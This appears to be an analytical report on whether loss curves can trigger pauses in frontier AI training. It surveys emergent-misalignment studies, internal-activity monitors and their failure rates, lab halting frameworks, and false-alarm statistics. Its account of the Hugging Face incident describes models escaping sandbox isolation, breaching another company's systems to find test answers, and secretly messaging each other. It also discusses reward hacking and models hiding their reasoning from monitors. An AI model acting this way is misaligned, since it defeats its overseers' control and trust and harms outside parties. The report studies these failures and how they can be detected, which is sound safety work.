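There is no good public measurement of this share. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who are industry analysts, write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major capability gains are coming from larger amounts of RL. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also describes a massive shift from scaling up pre-training to further training with RL. Ord is more sceptical about RL itself, attributes most of its benefit to longer reasoning when the model answers, and finds only some improvement when the length of reasoning is fixed. But models learn to use that longer reasoning during RL, so for monitoring purposes the gain still comes after pre-training.

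Much of the recent progress in mathematics, coding and long tasks with tools probably came from RL, as much of K2-Horizon's skill with tools did. An exact percentage would be misleading even if developers published test scores from before and after RL, because the gain depends on what pre-training has already taught the model. Developers could still compute next-token loss on a fixed text during RL, but RL doesn't aim to reduce that loss, so it need not fall when the model improves at the rewarded tasks. An alarm on pre-training loss would therefore miss much of the period in which frontier models gain the abilities that matter most for safety.

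### Emergent misalignment in fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

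The OpenAI team also produced misalignment with RL, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Misalignment increased as training progressed, so in this case behaviour worsened as reward rose. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, which a developer could look for. Reward hacking can have a similar effect, though less dependably. Anthropic found strong misalignment after its models learned to cheat in real coding environments. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, their models consistently learned to cheat but only sometimes became misaligned.

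During fine-tuning, the loss changes along with the behaviour but does not mark the transition. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared training loss with behaviour in Qwen and Phi-4 models. In most cases misalignment increased roughly logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuation. In others the loss fell quickly and then levelled off.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that misalignment tends to appear after the model has learned most of the task. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and tested them at eight checkpoints. In the runs that became misaligned, the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. That checkpoint was step 8 in both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, and steps 24 and 12 in the two Qwen3-235B runs.

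An alarm that went off as the model learned the task might therefore come before the misalignment. But only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs, and the other ten would presumably set off the same alarm when they learned to write insecure code. Which checkpoint counts as the last "safe" one also depends on the test, since a small amount of bad behaviour might not be statistically significant.

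### Do internal signals come first?

Earlier work by Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition inside the model during this kind of fine-tuning, with a spike in the gradient norm and a sudden turn in the direction of the weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for both in Qwen2.5-14B as they alternated between risky and safe financial advice. They froze the original weights and trained small added matrices, called adapters. To detect turns, they compared the adapter's weights v at step t with those five steps earlier and later:

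$$c_t = \cos\!\big(v_{t+5}-v_t,\;v_{t-5}-v_t\big)$$

This measure is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they double back. Both signals spiked at about step 200 in the first round of risky training, but the spikes did not coincide with a change in misbehaviour. In later rounds the direction kept swinging back and forth whether the model's behaviour was getting better or worse. The experiment used one model and mainly one dataset, but it shows that an alarm based on these signals can fail.

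As with emergent abilities, the scoring rule may exaggerate how sudden the change is. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if another model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50, so a gradual drift in alignment scores from 40 to 20 could look like a jump.

More specific internal signals work better. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into separate features, and found one that was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found related changes in other models, where features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became stronger and those for refusal and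 empathy became weaker.

The toxic persona feature also gave a kind of early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. Because each mixture was used to train a separate model, the result shows that the feature can reveal a problem the test misses, but it doesn't show that the feature changes earlier within a single run.

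Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did measure the timing within runs. They identified directions in a model's internal activity for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten steps, they measured how far the model had moved along each one, and a regression turned these movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On 468 checkpoints from datasets that they had not used for calibration, the monitors compared as follows:

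| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Total change in internal activity | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |

This is the best direct test of loss as an alarm for emergent misalignment, and it worked poorly. The monitor used the loss level at each checkpoint, so a detector for sudden changes might work somewhat better, but there is little reason to expect this because the curves Zhang and colleagues found were mostly gradual.

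Even the seven-trait monitor rarely gave advance warning. In four of 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the behaviour crossed the threshold. It went off at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in the other four. The average lead was 0.4 steps. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it mainly as a low-compute way to decide when to run full behavioural tests. This is a sensible use because the monitor catches nearly all the dangerous checkpoints.

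The monitors also need recalibrating for new situations. Of those calibrated on the smaller models, the version that had performed best missed every dangerous checkpoint on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. After recalibration on the new model, it missed 16.4%. Monitors calibrated on well-behaved models also failed on runs that started from an already misaligned model, and recalibration didn't make them reliable there.

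## What makes laboratories pause a run today

Developers already stop runs automatically when training becomes unstable, as the K2 Team did with K2-Horizon. Stopping because a model may have become dangerous is much rarer. The best-documented case is OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026, for which OpenAI mainly cited a security incident and capability test results, not a change in loss. OpenAI's written rules for halting development also rely on tests.

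### OpenAI's rules for halting development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas. Before OpenAI releases a model at the High level, it must have safeguards against the risk, and it needs suitable security while developing the model. At the Critical level, it needs safeguards during development even if it never plans a release. Until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough for that level, its rule is to "halt further development". The Critical levels are roughly as follows:

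| Area | What a Critical model can do |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
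| AI self-improvement | Do AI research at a superhuman level, or speed up progress so that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

These are thresholds of ability, like Karnofsky's, and OpenAI mostly uses tests to find out whether a model has reached them. It starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can follow these with slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw out the ability. The final judgement can also draw on any other evidence.

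An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a chosen delegate then decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Bostrom's worry about impatient managers applies here, because the person who can order a halt also runs the business that the halt would delay.

No rule in OpenAI's framework makes a change in loss a reason to test a model or stop a run. OpenAI treats unexpectedly fast progress as a warning, but it looks for this in models' capabilities. For example, a small update to a model below the High level usually needs no new safeguards, unless OpenAI has reason to believe the update made the model significantly more capable. The second definition of Critical self-improvement is a rate of progress, but it requires several months of evidence across generations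 of models, so OpenAI couldn't use it to stop a run soon after something changed.

OpenAI commits to running its automated tests before it deploys a model. It applies the framework to a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If those forecasts underestimate the risk, a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until training is over. A loss curve could contribute to such a forecast, although OpenAI doesn't mention this use.

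### Anthropic's change and the other frameworks

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Anthropic once made a broader commitment to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew this commitment in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. In June it called for a global pause in AI development, which would avoid that problem.

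This is a serious argument against long pauses by a single company, whether the trigger is a test result or a drop in loss. It's much weaker against stopping for a few days to run tests, since a competitor would gain little in that time. OpenAI's exception for competition is narrower. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. But it must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

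The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, compares six companies' approaches in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all name dangerous capabilities in advance, test whether a model has them and use the results to decide about safeguards or further development. Google's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's policy therefore share the basic design of OpenAI's, in which the main trigger is a test result. The Forum's examples are from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before Anthropic's 2026 change. One of the other companies could also still have an additional trigger based on loss.

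Compute and elapsed time mostly affect when developers run tests. Some earlier frameworks called for new tests each time "effective compute", which adjusts raw computing power for better algorithms, had grown by a fixed multiple. The Frontier Model Forum describes a simpler approach, in which developers exempt training runs below a compute threshold from full testing. The exemption may not cover specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers may also schedule a fuller assessment after a set period or a set improvement in benchmark scores, even if the model seems far from dangerous. These schedules are easy to follow, but a model can change a great deal between tests.

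Regulation also influences these rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law on transparency in frontier AI. It covers risk assessment, security and incident response, among other things. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, so that framework's tests for High and Critical capabilities still matter most.

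### Using loss to decide when to test

The Frontier Model Forum does give loss a role, as one of several "leading indicators" that a model may need thorough testing. It refers to perplexity, which is the loss in another form:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among seven or eight tokens. The Forum suggests measuring perplexity on scientific, technical or other specialised text during training. This can be useful earlier than ordinary benchmarks, since a model may do badly on those until developers have fine-tuned it.

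Testing on specialised text considerably reduces the dilution problem. The skill in the earlier example, which lowers the loss by 3 nats on one token in 10,000 of general text, would reduce perplexity on that text by only 0.03%. If it affected one token in 100 of a collection of virology papers, perplexity on those papers would fall by about 3%, which a developer could probably detect by testing successive checkpoints on them. But someone has to choose the right papers in advance, and a model that gets better at predicting virology papers can't necessarily guide a person through an experiment.

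The Forum focuses mainly on how a new model compares with earlier generations, not on sudden changes within a single run. If the indicators jump in an area relevant to risk, the Forum suggests investigating immediately and testing more thoroughly. If those tests confirm the concern, the developer might tighten security for the rest of training, restrict access to the model or add safeguards before using it internally. The Forum doesn't list a pause among these responses. It also recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores, because they can come from a faulty test or a deliberately underperforming model. The temporary falls in K2-Horizon's benchmark scores would have been worth investigating for this reason.

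The Forum says that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark improvement means for real-world ability, and that it's hard to extrapolate from early checkpoints to the finished model. Some developers have begun to build dashboards that show these indicators in real time, but this isn't established practice. The Forum's report therefore supports using loss to decide when to test, which is a much weaker role than triggering a mandatory pause.

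The time tests take is a better argument for pausing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and tests of specific dangerous skills take a few days to a couple of weeks. The K2 Team's entire RL stage took 4.7 days. A two-week test started during such a short stage would finish long after the stage ended, unless the developer paused training.

Whether that matters depends on the danger. An ability that lets unskilled people cause harm usually becomes a serious risk only after wide release, so the Forum thinks developers can deal with it closer to release. Other abilities are risky during training itself. A model might deceive the people testing it, be very dangerous if a sophisticated group stole its weights, or act on its own in unexpected ways, which at least one model had done by July 2026.

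### The Hugging Face incident

That month, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had tried to isolate the models from the internet, but they found a way to reach it. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on July 21. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release and whose safeguards it had reduced for the test.

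Warning signs had appeared during reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies of a model that were meant to work separately began leaving each other messages in May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access, late that month. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the messages or understand how significant they were.

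OpenAI later searched its records of an RL run that had contributed to the model. It found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had both become more common as training went on. These trends are the sort of early signal a tripwire should detect, but OpenAI found them by examining the model's actions and written reasoning. The RL loss would have been a poor guide because it doesn't measure performance. Reward could also have been misleading, since OpenAI found that training had reinforced some of the probing.

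The break-in happened during an evaluation, when developers don't update a model's weights, so there was no training loss to monitor. A rule based on loss could at most have prompted someone to examine the model earlier, during training, and OpenAI has not reported any sudden change in loss that would have triggered such a rule.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop the evaluation. The estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A fair test would use incidents that nobody had studied when designing the monitor.

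OpenAI already had a monitoring system in July, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that reserves the strongest checks for models a developer expects to be dangerous has this weakness, because the model that most needs monitoring may be the one whose abilities surprise the developer.

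Capability tests can miss problems as well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-release tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. The pause applied to use rather than training, but it also followed from what people saw the model do.

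### Astra and the two-week pause

While OpenAI was investigating the break-in, it was also testing Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, but its test results gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down. The main steps were:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| From July 19 | Began stopping the cybersecurity evaluations, then paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
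| August 7 | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements | Tests and expert assessments could not rule out Critical cyber capability |
| August 18 | Announced a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold | The incident, the Astra results and rapid progress in internal research |
| August 28 | Restarted the large RL run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
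| September 1 | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Further tests and expert assessments |

The finding of August 7 came quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) refers to test results from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached the night before. OpenAI acted before it was sure, as Karnofsky's idea of a buffer recommends. But the announcement doesn't reveal how long Astra had been capable of such attacks before anyone tested it. Measurements that take little compute and can be made between tests would be most useful for shortening that delay.

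*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the wider slowdown. During the two-week pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research environments, had people attack them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring to more kinds of work. It then continued with smaller training runs and tests. It wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before starting the largest run.

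OpenAI's explanations of the pause differ in emphasis. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Yet in its own announcement, OpenAI listed the Hugging Face incident first among the developments behind the slowdown. Chief executive Sam Altman gave another reason, telling the journalist Alex Heath, whom the newsletter thezvi quotes, that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

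These reasons are compatible, since a model that can break into well-protected systems is more worrying if it also ignores its instructions. None of them involves a sudden change in loss. Public explanations don't cover everything that engineers saw, so the loss may have been an undisclosed factor, but OpenAI has given no sign that it was.

Evidence much more specific than any loss curve settled the question in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the training data might have contained some of the answers, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also found that it could break out of a well-protected web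 browser and take full control of a well-protected operating system.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. On August 18, many Astra jobs were still paused, but some training and testing continued because they met the new security requirements.

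OpenAI has a reasonable defence. In August it had found only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. By the time it confirmed that Astra had reached this level, it had introduced stronger safeguards and judged them sufficient for release. A complete halt might also have stopped safety tests it needed. When it moved jobs into the more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment work.

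The case still shows how much discretion a company has under a rule it wrote itself. OpenAI decided when Astra had reached the threshold, which safeguards were adequate and whether they were in place. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18, when Astra might already have reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as future work.

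OpenAI reported that the slowdown was also very expensive and delayed its frontier research, but did not publish the total cost. Experts told *Fortune* that just the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A developer is more likely to accept such costs after a real break-in or a worrying test result than after an unexplained dip in training loss.

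### Monitoring with the authority to pause

OpenAI came out of the slowdown with a monitoring system that can lead directly to a pause. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires it for all RL and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all other use with tools too. The system works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
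2. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system brings concerning activity to light.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

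If both time limits are met, a serious problem could lead to a pause in about an hour. The most important feature is that the activity pauses unless the teams can show that the alert is false, so they don't need to prove that the model is dangerous before stopping it. This makes a missed danger less likely but leads to some unnecessary pauses. OpenAI has not published how often these alerts are false, so outsiders can't judge how many pauses would be unnecessary.

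OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as generating the output it checks, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. If a job needs 1,000 chips to generate the model's attempts at problems, monitoring them would need about 200 more. The 20% is relative to generating the monitored output, not to all of OpenAI's computing, so Constantin's description of it as a fifth of the machine is too broad. Monitoring still takes much more computing power than reading a loss that the training software already calculates, but OpenAI accepted that to learn what its models were doing.

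The system may become less reliable as models improve. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, warns that OpenAI can depend less and less on reading its models' written reasoning. Models are getting better at controlling what they write, and they can do more without writing down their reasoning. The detectors in the first stage avoid part of this problem because they use internal activity. But Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitors, which also used internal activity, needed recalibrating on a new model, and OpenAI's detectors could too.

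OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and also halts it if the system itself fails. The system covers output generated for RL and evaluations, where the Hugging Face incident and its early signs occurred. Ordinary pre-training doesn't require the model to generate anything, so halting output would not stop a pre-training run. A developer would need a separate mechanism for that, such as the K2 Team's automatic restarts.

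OpenAI staff had seen early signs before the incident, but these didn't lead to an adequate response. The company therefore also began writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. A faster or earlier alarm wouldn't have helped much in May if the people who received it had treated it as a minor technical problem. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

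### Requiring evidence before a run continues

In late September, OpenAI proposed a stricter approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this, and acknowledged that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI.

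OpenAI's proposal would let a run continue only if the developer could explain why continuing was safe, whereas a tripwire lets it continue until something goes wrong. Requiring an explanation could help with dangers that no alarm covers, but a smooth loss curve would add little to that explanation.

One reason to prefer the stricter approach is that large training runs, as Pachocki's essay describes them, are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. The essay says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary. Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns to become common, but also wants widely mandated safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Such standards would answer part of Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, since competitors would have to meet them too.

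## What a loss-based tripwire could look like

A developer who wanted a loss-based tripwire today would have to design it, but most of the parts exist. Software already monitors the loss in large training runs and restarts a run when its loss rises, and researchers measure loss separately on text about viruses or hacking. The hard part is deciding how large a change should trigger the tripwire, because a monitor sensitive enough to detect a narrow ability will also often go off by chance.

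### Which loss to watch

Total training loss takes no extra work to track, but it is the least sensitive choice because it averages over so much text. *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* (2026), for example, compares seven versions of one language model, each trained further with a different way of writing protein structures as tokens. Their final losses on general text were within 0.003 nats of each other, even though their accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranged from 72.6% to 76.3%. That gap is only 13 of the 350 questions used, so part of it may be chance.

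Measuring held-out loss separately for each subject avoids much of this dilution. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) did this for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics while testing a way to build models whose dangerous knowledge can be switched off. Each subject made up about one token in 400 of the training text, so a gain on virology papers would hardly change the total loss but would show fully on a separate virology curve.

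Roland and colleagues also converted losses into amounts of training. For each subject they fitted a curve that predicts loss from the training step, then read it backwards to find the step at which a normal run would reach a given loss. A monitor could use the same conversion within a single run:

$$\text{progress ratio} = \frac{L_i^{-1}(\ell)}{s}$$

Here s is the current step, ℓ is the measured loss on subject i, and $L_i^{-1}$ converts that loss into the step at which the developer expected it. If the virology loss at step 100,000 is the loss the developer expected at step 150,000, the ratio is 1.5. A small difference in loss can change the ratio a lot. If the loss falls as the 0.05th power of the number of steps, a loss 1% below the forecast puts the model 22% ahead of schedule.

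Large differences in subject loss go with large differences in ability. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. It also scored around chance on two medical exams, but did not do noticeably worse in other subjects. This supports subject loss as a measure of knowledge, but Rathi and Radford compared finished models that differed enormously. Nobody has shown that a small, sudden fall in loss on virology papers means a model can suddenly help someone grow a virus.

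A developer can measure an ability more directly by tracking the loss on correct answers to test questions. *DETER* (2026), another study of suppressing medical knowledge, uses this measure alongside the loss on medical documents. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the measure helps by dividing the spread of results between models by the variation between one model's last few checkpoints. For models with 1 billion parameters, switching from scores to answer loss raised this ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming problems in MBPP, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on school mathematics. The ratio describes differences between models, not jumps within a run, but a measure that varies less between checkpoints is also easier to monitor.

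| Signal | Extra work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total training loss | None | Hides narrow abilities |
| Departure from a forecast of total loss | Smaller runs with matching settings | Still an average over all the text |
| Held-out loss by subject | Collecting and cleaning text on each subject | Predicting text about a task is not the same as doing it |
| Loss on correct answers | Writing questions and reference answers | Covers only what somebody thought to ask |
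| Internal measures | Research on each ability | Few abilities have a known precursor |

The evidence of advance warning is strongest for internal measures, because Howe's precursor appeared well before the ability. For larger models, Howe suggests training comparison models in which the ability can't form, and recalibrating after any change to the training recipe that could affect the timing. Models like Rathi and Radford's, with one subject such as medicine removed from the training text, could serve as those comparison models. They could also help test a subject-loss alarm, because any alarm for medical ability in a model trained on almost no medical text is probably false.

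### An expected path from smaller runs

A tripwire for sudden changes has to compare the loss with a predicted value. The simplest prediction is that the loss will continue its recent trend, but this fails whenever the developer changes the learning rate. Developers can make a better prediction from smaller runs that use the same learning rate schedule.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that loss curves from models of different sizes can have almost exactly the same shape. Suppose that a model with p parameters has this loss after t tokens, in suitable units:

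$$L(t,p) = L_0 + t^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu}$$

$L_0$ is the loss that no amount of training or size can remove, and μ and ν are constants. To use computing power efficiently, a developer gives larger models more tokens, so that the two other terms end up in a fixed ratio r. Subtracting $L_0$ and dividing by the final value then gives, at a fraction x of the run,

$$\ell(x) = \frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1}$$

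The formula no longer depends on model size. Real loss curves are more complicated because the learning rate changes, but the curves for different model sizes still matched when every model followed the same schedule. For much of the later part of training, the curves differed less between sizes than between runs of one size with different random seeds.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, made this work for language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They simply divided each curve by its final loss. For the curves to match, the models needed the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter, and the same value of

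$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay and D the total number of tokens. τ is roughly the share of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates.

The comparison exposed a fault in the training of their 1.8-billion-parameter model. Even with smoothing, the model's ordinary loss curve showed a rise only after 90% of the run. Comparing it with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that it had begun to drift at about 60%, just after the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical error that occurred only with certain batch sizes in the code that computed the loss. When the team fixed the error and resumed from before the drift, the run followed the expected path.

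This diagnosis is impressive, but the team located the 60% point while investigating and did not report a live alarm there. It also involved a rise in loss relative to the forecast, and a fall might be harder to interpret. Late in the same models' longest runs, the larger models' training loss fell further than expected while their held-out loss stayed on its forecast. An alarm on training loss would have indicated unusually fast learning, even though the models were no better than expected on new text.

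*K2-Horizon* extends the comparison to production runs. Its four models with between 3.7 and 36 billion parameters, all trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, followed nearly the same normalised curve. The comparison excludes the 375-billion-parameter flagship, which was trained on less text and with a data mix that changed partway through. A tripwire would most need to cover the largest model, but that model's recipe may have no exact match among smaller runs.

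These curves are also hard to use during a run because nobody knows the final loss in advance. Bergsma and colleagues usually estimated it by aligning the new curve with a smaller model's curve between 25% and 50% of the way through training. The forecast is therefore weak in the first half of the run, and a lasting fall in loss during the alignment period could lower the estimate and go unnoticed. The alternative is to extrapolate the final loss from smaller models before training starts.

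Even a perfect forecast of total loss could miss a jump in one subject, because the other subjects dilute it, so a developer would want to forecast the loss on each subject separately. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that abilities can appear at very different steps in otherwise identical runs, so it would be better to base these forecasts on several small runs than on one. If all the smaller models show the same jump, the forecast will include it and the jump won't trigger a pause in the larger run. That is acceptable, because the developer can study the ability in the smaller models first.

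### Falls that have nothing to do with a new ability

Instability mostly raises the loss, while learning lowers it. A developer should therefore alert the engineers who keep the run stable when the loss rises, and the people who test for dangerous abilities when it falls below the forecast. The K2 Team's automatic monitor covers only rises, so a capability tripwire would need a second detector for unexpected falls.

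Many falls have innocent causes, and most of these can be ruled out with a simple check:

| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| A planned cut in the learning rate | Compare with smaller runs on the same schedule |
| New training data that is easier to predict | Use the same held-out text before and after the switch |
| Longer inputs | Keep the held-out passages at a fixed length |
| Averaging several checkpoints | Start a new forecast from the averaged model |
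| Recovery from a spike | Count only falls below the level before the spike |
| Repeated training text | See whether held-out loss fell as well |
| Held-out text leaking into the training data | Repeat the measurement on newly written text |

A planned switch in training data needs particular care. If the new mix contains more biology papers, a fall in held-out virology loss over the next few thousand steps reflects real learning, and the developer may not have anticipated how good the model would become at virology.

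Comparing similar texts helps rule out some other causes of a change in loss. Roland and colleagues included general scientific papers in their main training data and processed them the same way as the papers on dangerous subjects, so that differences would reflect knowledge rather than formatting. A monitor could likewise track the gap in loss between virology papers and other biology papers. A learning-rate cut would lower the loss on both, whereas a specific gain in virology would widen the gap.

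The subjects also need separate thresholds. In *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a family of models that grew in stages, the 9-billion-parameter version had a held-out loss of 1.54 nats on code and more than 4 on web text. A fall of 0.05 nats is a much larger proportional change on code than on web text.

### How many false alarms?

Suppose a developer monitors 200 subjects during a run of 450,000 steps, the length of the K2-Horizon flagship's pre-training, and measures the loss on each every 1,000 steps. That makes 450 measurements per subject and 90,000 tests in total. Assume that differences from the forecast are independent and normally distributed, and that only losses below the forecast count.

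A common rule is to raise an alarm when a result is more than three standard deviations (three sigma) from its expected value. The chance of such a fall is 0.00135 per test, so the expected number of false alarms is

$$90{,}000 \times 0.00135 \approx 120$$

To get only one false alarm per run on average, the developer has to set the threshold at about 4.2 sigma. This makes the alarm less sensitive, but by less than one might expect. If the standard deviation is 0.01 nats, the results are:

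| Rule | False alarms per run | Smallest fall caught 90% of the time | Chance of catching a fall of 0.03 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test beyond 3 sigma | 120 | 0.043 nats | 50% |
| One test beyond 4.2 sigma | 1 | 0.055 nats | 11% |
| Two tests in a row beyond 2.7 sigma | 1 | 0.043 nats | 38% |

The last column shows the earlier example of a skill that lowers the loss by 3 nats on one in every 100 tokens in a collection of virology papers. The stricter threshold would usually miss this gain in any single test. Requiring two positive results in a row is a better compromise, because a real gain should last while a chance fluctuation usually doesn't. This restores most of the lost sensitivity and delays the alarm by only 1,000 steps.

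Reducing the noise helps even more. If the standard deviation were 0.005 nats, a single test with a 4.2-sigma threshold would detect the 0.03-nat fall 96% of the time. A developer could reach that level by averaging results from four neighbouring checkpoints, if their errors are independent. Cleaner test text would also help by making the fall larger. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated documents from their medical test set, then removed unrelated tokens from the remaining documents.

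By contrast, monitoring 20 subjects instead of 200 lowers the threshold for one false alarm per run only from 4.2 to 3.7 sigma. It therefore makes more sense to keep a long list than to guess which few subjects will matter.

Both assumptions are optimistic. Losses on related subjects move together, so false alarms would come in clusters, although this alone wouldn't change their average number. Extreme values are also more common than a normal distribution predicts, as K2-Horizon's hundreds of spikes show. An error in the forecast itself is the most serious problem. If the expected path for a subject is 0.05 nats too high, the monitor will go off at nearly every test, and waiting for a second result won't help. A developer should set thresholds from the errors in earlier runs and use the normal distribution only as a rough guide.

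### From a saved checkpoint to a pause

An alarm that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if the first response costs little. A developer could arrange the responses in four levels:

| Level | What triggers it | What the developer does |
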